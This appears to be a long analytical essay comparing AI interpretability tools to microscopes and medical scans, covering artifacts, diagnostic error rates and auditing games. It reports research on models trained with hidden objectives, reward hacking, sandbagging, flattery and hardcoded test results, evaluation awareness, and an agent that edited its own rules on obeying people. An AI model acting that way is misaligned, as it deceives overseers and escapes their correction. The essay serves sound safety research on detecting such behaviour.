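The philosopher Ian Hacking discussed this problem for microscopes in the article "Do We See Through a Microscope?" and in "Microscopes", a chapter of his 1983 book *Representing and Intervening*. The chapter begins with the fact that microscopes don't work like eyes. In 1873, Ernst Abbe explained that even an ordinary light microscope forms its image from light that diffracts, or spreads out, as it passes through fine structures in the specimen. Hacking thinks this need not worry anyone, since people before Abbe rightly believed much of what they saw despite having a mistaken theory of how they saw it. For him, an image is a good map if, artifacts aside, it shows structures arranged as they are in the specimen.

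Hacking uses an example from his first visit to a laboratory to explain how biologists recognize artifacts. An electron microscope shows small dots, called dense bodies, in blood platelets. To find out whether the microscope was producing them, researchers mounted slices of platelets on a metal grid with a letter in each square. They photographed the slices with the electron microscope, then looked at the same squares with a fluorescence microscope, which detects light from a dye. The dots appeared in the same places. The two microscopes rely on unrelated physical processes, so he says it would be "a preposterous coincidence" if both had produced the same false pattern. His mentor, Richard Skaer, had expected to prove that the dots were artifacts but gave up the idea within five minutes of examining the results.

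People can also use the grid to calibrate microscopes, because they know in advance what it should look like. Its makers draw a large lettered grid in pen and ink, shrink it photographically and deposit metal on the result. About a dozen kinds of microscope then show the same letters.

Biologists also intervene. They push a fine glass needle into one part of a cell and watch the fluid come out where they expect it to from the image. Hacking believes people learn to see with a microscope by doing such things, not just by looking.

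The philosopher Bas van Fraassen is more skeptical. In *Constructive Empiricism Now* (2001), he suggests thinking of a microscope as an engine that produces new things for us to look at, rather than as a window. He compares its images to rainbows, which he calls "public hallucinations". Everyone can see and photograph a rainbow, but there is no arch in the sky. We can compare a tree's reflection in water with the tree, but we can't compare the image of a paramecium, a single-celled organism, with the organism itself, so we have to assume that they match. He doesn't deny that paramecia exist, and claims only that it would be reasonable to leave the question open.

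The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* reports van Fraassen's objection that Hacking's grid argument assumes the grid was successfully shrunk, which is the point in dispute. Van Fraassen also argues that agreement between many microscopes doesn't settle the question unless we already believe that every lasting similarity must have a true explanation. Seager, in *Ground Truth and Virtual Reality*, calls this reply formally correct but unsatisfying, and most people who have used a microscope will probably agree.

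Van Fraassen's doubts about microscopes have more force for language models, because it is clearer what people can check. Developers can compare an activation with an SAE's reconstruction of it, as we can compare a tree with its reflection, but they have no list of the model's own concepts to compare with the SAE's features. They therefore observe a low reconstruction error but assume that the model itself uses those features. Van Fraassen would allow them to rely on the features in their work without believing that the model contains them. Méloux and colleagues recommend much the same attitude, treating explanations as models that are useful for prediction and control.

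### Features and graphs under the same tests

Independent methods for finding features agree little. Comparing SAEs of different sizes or with different seeds is like comparing images from two microscopes whose specimens went through the same fixative. Methods that don't use a sparse dictionary are a better test. Arora and colleagues worked directly with neurons to study how another model answers questions that lead from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. They also found a step for the state, and they could change the answer by changing a small set of neurons.

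That is good support for the two steps in the Dallas graph. It doesn't confirm any particular feature, because the neurons divide up the same step differently. For arithmetic, the methods give conflicting results. Attribution graphs show lookup tables, while other methods show numbers arranged along a helix. A test as strong as the one on dense bodies would apply both kinds of method to the same model and prompts, and compare the results item by item.

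Interpretability researchers do have calibration objects, and van Fraassen's objection to the grid doesn't apply to them. When researchers set a small network's weights by hand, anyone can read the weights to check that the network came out as planned. The results have been mixed. One cross-layer transcoder merged two steps of a hand-built network into one, and a transcoder trained on Olah's toy model added a feature that the model did not have. These failures tell researchers which artifacts to look for in real graphs. But success with a hand-built network would prove less than success with the lettered grid, because the grid lies next to the cells under the same microscope, while hand-built networks are far simpler than any language model.

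*Circuit-Diff* comes closer, because it changed a known fact inside a real model. The drop in the replacement score established that a graph can show that something is missing, but it did not establish that the features in the graph were right.

Researchers can also intervene in a model far more precisely than a biologist can in a cell. But to change a feature, they add or subtract a direction that comes from the same dictionary they use to observe the model. If the dictionary has combined two concepts, the intervention changes both, and the result may still match their prediction. Changing the prompt avoids this problem because it doesn't require a dictionary.

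The comparison fails most clearly on what the instrument is supposed to find. Biologists identify the structures in a cell by their chemistry as well as their appearance, and Hacking thinks microscopy would be blind without this. He recalls that *Life* magazine printed an electron micrograph in 1947 as "the first photograph of the gene". The molecular biologist Gunther Stent later said that the title made no sense, because biologists did not yet understand well enough what a gene was. Researchers who announce that they have found a model's features are in a similar position, because the definition of a feature is still vague.

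### Judging a microscope by its discoveries

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic have another answer to such doubts. They believe case studies are the best way to judge their method, just as a microscope's usefulness depends on the discoveries it makes possible. History supports this view, since microscopists made real discoveries long before Abbe explained how their instruments worked and would have lost a great deal by waiting for his explanation.

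Discoveries count in an instrument's favor only after someone has distinguished them from artifacts. In the late 1960s, the mesosome, a structure seen in bacteria under the electron microscope, seemed to be a discovery because it appeared reliably and fitted a theory of how bacteria separate their DNA. It was an artifact, so anyone who cited it as evidence of the microscope's quality would have been wrong.

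The objection is especially strong against Anthropic's case studies, which its researchers call "existence proofs". One example is enough to prove that a mechanism exists, but only if the example is real.

Lindsey and colleagues also check their graphs with validation experiments. They tried to choose their case studies before running those experiments, which makes it harder to keep only the examples that pass. But the experiments use directions from the same dictionary as the graphs, so they can't fully replace a check with an independent instrument.

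The comparison also depends on which period's microscope people have in mind. In 1800, the anatomist Xavier Bichat banned microscopes from his laboratory, complaining that in such poor conditions each observer "sees in his own way". Hacking considers the ban perfectly sensible for its time. In the 1860s, scientists were still debating whether the globules they saw in living tissue were real, and the globules turned out to be artifacts. By 1983, biologists could check one another's results with many unrelated instruments.

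Today's AI microscope falls between the two. Its users can intervene and repeat an experiment exactly, which puts them well ahead of Bichat's contemporaries. But for most of their discoveries, they have not yet found a second instrument that works on a different principle. One of the few exceptions is the model's step from a city to its state, which researchers have also found without a sparse dictionary.

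## Whether a clean scan could show that a model is safe

Doctors can rely on an imperfect scan partly because they know roughly how often it misses a disease and how often it raises a false alarm. Calling a tool an "MRI for AI" implies that it can diagnose models, so its error rates have to be known too.

Amodei hopes for a "brain scan" with a "high probability" of finding many kinds of problems, including tendencies to lie or deceive, power-seeking and weaknesses to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). It would also show the strengths and weaknesses of the model as a whole. In April 2025, he forecast that this would take 5 to 10 years, which points to between 2030 and 2035, and said he would "bet strongly" on it. Anthropic itself wanted to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" sooner, by 2027. His essay gives no figure for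 "reliably" or "most".

He wants to look inside models because talking to them is a poor test for deception. He compares such conversations to asking people whether they are terrorists, which may teach you something but is obviously unreliable.

### What a clean result is worth

A diagnostic test's sensitivity is how often it flags cases that have the problem, and its specificity is how often it clears cases that don't.

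Suppose developers scan 1,000 models, and 100 of them have a serious problem. Before the scan, each model has a 10 percent chance of being faulty. Suppose also that the scan wrongly flags 10 percent of the healthy models, so its specificity is 90 percent.

| | Sensitivity 10% | Sensitivity 50% | Sensitivity 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty models flagged | 10 | 50 | 90 |
| Faulty models cleared | 90 | 50 | 10 |
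| Healthy models cleared | 810 | 810 | 810 |
| Share of cleared models that are faulty | 10% | 5.8% | 1.2% |

A clean scan lowers the risk that a model is faulty from 10 percent to 5.8 percent if the scan has 50 percent sensitivity, and to 1.2 percent if it has 90 percent. With 10 percent sensitivity, a clean scan leaves the risk at 10 percent, because the scan flags healthy and faulty models equally often. A developer who used any of the three scans could truthfully report that it had found nothing.

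In general,

risk after a clean scan = p(1 − s) ÷ [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)c]

where p is the risk before the scan, s is the sensitivity and c is the specificity. The starting risk matters a great deal. If half the models were faulty, a clean scan would leave a risk of 36 percent at 50 percent sensitivity and 10 percent at 90 percent sensitivity.

The acceptable risk depends on how much harm a faulty model could do. To lower the risk from 10 percent to 0.1 percent in this example, the scan would need a sensitivity of about 99.2 percent.

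A scan that detects "most" problems may also miss some kinds entirely. Suppose 80 of the 100 faulty models have common kinds of problem, and the scan catches 95 percent of those models. It can't detect the problems in the other 20 and flags those models only by accident. It then clears 22 faulty models, and the risk after a clean result is only 2.6 percent. But 18 of the 22 have a problem that the scan can't detect, so developers would learn nothing by scanning those models again.

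### Why nobody knows the sensitivity

Doctors measure a scanner's sensitivity by using it on patients whose disease they have confirmed in some other way, such as surgery. Researchers have no agreed way to confirm that a language model has a hidden tendency to deceive.

Researchers also cannot work out the sensitivity from the share of a model that their tools explain. If a graph traces 60 percent of the influence on an answer, the mechanism they are looking for may lie entirely in that 60 percent or entirely in the rest. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, on artificial data with known features, three of four leading SAE designs explained about 71 percent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features. A search for a true feature picked at random would therefore have failed more than nine times out of ten. SAEs may do better on real models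 than on this data.

A scan also covers only the prompts that researchers choose. If a problem shows up in 1 percent of conversations, a sample of 50 has about a 40 percent chance of including at least one of them. Even a perfect tool would therefore probably miss the problem, unless it could detect the tendency while the model was behaving normally. Detecting dormant problems is a large part of why people want to look inside models, but it is also the hardest ability to test.

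Researchers could estimate the scan's sensitivity by running it on models with known problems, but they would need many models to show that it is high. If the scan found the problem in every model, they would need 5 models to show with 95 percent confidence that its sensitivity is above 50 percent, 29 to show that it is above 90 percent, and about 370 to show that it is above the 99.2 percent in the example. These numbers assume that the known problems are a random sample of the ones that matter. Developers can't draw such a sample when they want the scan to find problems that nobody has thought of.

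### Looking for planted flaws

The nearest substitute is an auditing game, in which one team plants a flaw in a model and others try to find it. Sam Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues ran the best-known one in 2025. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, a kind of reward hacking (exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored). Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). Amodei adds that some of the successful teams used interpretability tools productively.

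The game showed that skilled people can find a planted flaw with a mixture of methods, but the success of three of the four teams doesn't mean that interpretability has a sensitivity of 75 percent. All four teams examined the same model for the same flaw, so the game tested only one problem. The teams also knew that something was wrong with the model, and they had no sound model to examine, so the game couldn't measure how often they would report a flaw that wasn't there. Its results therefore can't be used to estimate how likely a model is to be safe when a scan finds nothing.

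Marks later gave SAEs less of the credit. In an online discussion, he wrote that semantic search, which finds text by its meaning, had proved a good alternative in the game. He added that the model's training data was easier to understand without interpretability than he and his colleagues had realized.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a later game that did include healthy models. In the first phase, the investigators wrongly flagged all three. But the researchers say that ten models and one team of investigators are too few to estimate detection rates.

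Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent so they could repeat the game many times. They chose 14 behaviors, such as flattery, invented citations and a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They trained each behavior into a model in four ways, which made 56 models, none of which readily discloses its behavior when asked. In each run, the agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses, and the run succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each tool.

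With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58 percent without using the model's internals. This tool used a second AI model to write many varied openings for the model under investigation to continue. SAEs helped little on any of the four types of model.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did help in one case. Some models were skeptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific laws. On one version of these models, the agent discovered the skepticism in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE, whose features pointed it toward AI governance. Three other tools did better, with 14 or 15 successes each.

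In another case, a model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results directly into its code. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which were a clue, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behavior. This suggests that a scan's sensitivity depends on the reader as well as the instrument. A more capable agent might have done better with the same features.

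These success rates aren't sensitivities in the medical sense either. An investigator who gets ten guesses and knows there is something to find has an easier job than a developer deciding whether to release a model. The benchmark included no healthy models, so it can't measure false alarms. Even if an agent found all 14 behaviors every time, the result would only support a claim that its sensitivity is at least about 81 percent for problems like those 14.

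Planted problems may also be unlike natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training of this kind changes a small, easily interpreted part of a model, so a problem that emerged gradually might be harder to find. Their results also depended heavily on how they planted the behavior. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which uses the same kind of test, says it is unclear whether a tool's benefits on planted behaviors carry over to natural ones.

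### A test for one known problem

Researchers can measure sensitivity much more easily when they know what they are looking for and have plenty of examples. The usual tool is a linear probe. It gives every number in an activation a weight and adds up the results:

score = w · x + b

Here x is the activation, and researchers fit the weights w and the constant b to examples labeled as having or lacking some property. A score above a threshold counts as a detection. Probes don't need a dictionary.

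In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a comparison of probes on raw activations with probes on SAE features. The probes had to recognize harmful intent in users' requests to Gemma 2 9B. They were trained on 4,046 requests and tested on 3,850 from other sources, including harmless requests that looked harmful and harmful ones that didn't. The researchers thought SAEs might have an advantage because a probe limited to a few meaningful features seemed less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training examples.

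The ordinary probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar requests. No single SAE feature separated even the training examples well. About 20 features together did, but they were clearly worse than the ordinary probe on the unfamiliar requests. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

The researchers also trained an ordinary probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation. This probe did significantly worse on the unfamiliar requests than a probe trained on the activation itself. This suggests that the reconstruction error contained information about harmful intent that a safety check for this task needed.

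The SAEs were useful for finding faults in the data, such as differences in formatting between the harmful and harmless examples, including whether they ended in brackets. But in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) got similar results on this kind of task using simple methods without SAEs.

The team deprioritized basic research on SAEs partly because of these results. Smith and colleagues still expected SAEs to help with exploring mysterious failures, but doubted that they would be a game changer.

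Marks disputed what the experiment shows, arguing that even if an SAE broke activations down perfectly, a probe limited to a few of its features might not generalize better than an ordinary one. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, replied that the size of the gap still implied a failure to find the right concepts, and that the team had also relied on several other disappointing results. Marks is probably right that the experiment can't test whether an SAE's dictionary is complete, but it is a fair test of whether current SAEs are the best way to detect a problem that people can already describe.

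The probe's success doesn't mean that a clean scan could show that a model is safe, though. People can label thousands of harmful requests, but they have no such collection of advanced models with secret goals, and they can't train a probe to detect a problem that nobody has named. SAEs attracted interest partly because they learn features without labels. Marks wrote that many people had seen them as a step toward "enumerative safety", a plan that depends on an exhaustive and highly accurate account of what a model computes. He thought those people had good reason to be disappointed, but he had never been sure that such an account would be much more valuable than a vague, approximate one.

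### What Anthropic says in 2026

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of the company's safety goals, does not mention the 2027 goal for interpretability. The roadmap included a related goal until October. In the May 2026 version, Anthropic promised assessments of Claude's behavior that would draw on interpretability research, and said it would check its methods on intentionally misaligned models. Those checks could provide the kind of evidence needed to interpret a clean result.

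In an update on October 19, Anthropic wrote that interpretability had become an important part of its assessments and that "all recent system cards" include evidence from it. It said it had also tested its safety arguments on misaligned models, though "not as extensively as we had intended". It then retired the goal while it considers which goals are most effective for alignment. None of the remaining goals in its public roadmap is about interpretability. Anthropic may still be pursuing the 2027 target, but it has not publicly reported a detection rate that would show how close it is.

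Evidence in a system card can be useful without being a diagnosis. For example, a model's good behavior in a test is less informative if the model recognizes that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda cited Anthropic's work on this in Claude Sonnet, where simple steering (adding a chosen direction to the activations) worked better than more complex methods. Interpretability improved a behavioral test, but the developers still had to judge the model by what it did.

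A clean scan would need the same qualification that Anthropic added to its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. Three days after publishing the update, Anthropic amended two sections to make clear that they were about risks from failures similar to those it had already identified in that model, not about all future alignment risks.

Outsiders may soon be able to check more of this. According to the roadmap, Anthropic has committed to embedding independent evaluators and giving them deeper access to its models and internal information than external evaluators typically get.

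### How much to rely on a scan

In their AI Frontiers commentary, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott think the field should plan on mechanistic interpretability failing. A large model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind might fill a kilobyte. That much compression has to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They also cite the field's record, including a 2023 project in which DeepMind researchers spent months on one task in a model with 70 billion parameters. The components they identified did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

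This argument is strong against explaining a whole model but weaker against detecting problems, because a test can detect something without explaining it, as Google DeepMind's ordinary probe did. Hendrycks and Hiscott would probably agree, since they favor methods that look for patterns across many neurons at once. But those methods also have difficulty with unusual cases.

Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, doubts that any current approach can make a superintelligent system safe with high reliability, by which he tentatively means a 99.9 percent chance of stopping a catastrophe. It seems especially hard to him to prove that a model contains no mechanism for deception. He asks how researchers would know they hadn't missed one, and whether they would need to understand 90 percent of the model or 99.99 percent.

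One reader suggested that if researchers understood 99.9 percent of a model, they could avoid the problem by running only that part and leaving out whatever might be hiding in the rest. Another replied that existing explanations account for at most roughly 20 to 50 percent of even the tiny parts of models they cover. The closest thing to the proposal so far is the uncorrected replacement model from *Circuit Tracing*, which often gives a different answer from the original model.

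Nanda recommends using interpretability as one layer of defense among several. He thinks it is unfair to dismiss behavioral tests because they can fail while treating interpretability as infallible. The layers help most when they fail on different models. If two tests each have 50 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity, and their errors are independent, 25 of the 100 faulty models and 729 of the 900 healthy ones pass both. A model that passes both then has a 3.3 percent risk of being faulty. If the two tests always agree, the second adds nothing and the risk stays at 5.8 percent. However, the independent tests together raise false alarms on 171 healthy models instead of 90.

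He is least sure how much AI could help interpretability research, and says in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that he can't predict what large numbers of AI systems working as researchers might achieve, for instance by inspecting every SAE feature in detail. That caveat matters more now than when he wrote it, because Anthropic's roadmap says that AI could plausibly automate or greatly accelerate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. But even inspecting every feature would not reveal a concept that the SAE's dictionary doesn't contain.

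In *Model Medicine* (2026), the physician Jihoon Jeong takes the MRI comparison more literally than most. Jeong's free software, "Neural MRI", groups existing interpretability methods into modes that correspond to different kinds of hospital scan. One mode shows how a model's layers are organized, another records which parts are active on a prompt, and a third looks for anomalies.

Jeong tried it on small models with around 3 billion parameters and found a problem with specificity. Given the same prompts, a Gemma model spread its activity across all its layers, while a Llama model concentrated nearly all of it in the first two MLP layers. Either model looks abnormal if the other is the standard. Jeong therefore suggests comparing a model with itself, for example before and after further training. This fits Amodei's comparison to a doctor rescanning a patient after treatment, but a problem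 present from the start would be part of the baseline.

Jeong says that Neural MRI "cannot diagnose a model", just as a brain MRI can't diagnose depression. It is the first of five proposed layers of assessment and the only one that is complete. The others cover how a model behaves, the instructions and tools it works with, and how it changes over time. Jeong describes an AI agent that could edit the file defining its personality and rules. In 30 days, it made 12 changes to that file, including to its rules on obeying people. Its weights stayed exactly the same, so a scan of them would have shown no difference.

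Amodei's position is closer to Nanda's than the phrase "MRI for AI" suggests. He wants to use the scan alongside other methods for training and aligning models, and he writes that progress is not "an all-or-nothing matter", since every advance makes problems easier to find. He also opposed a law that would make companies scan their models, at least at that stage, because it wasn't clear what it should require.
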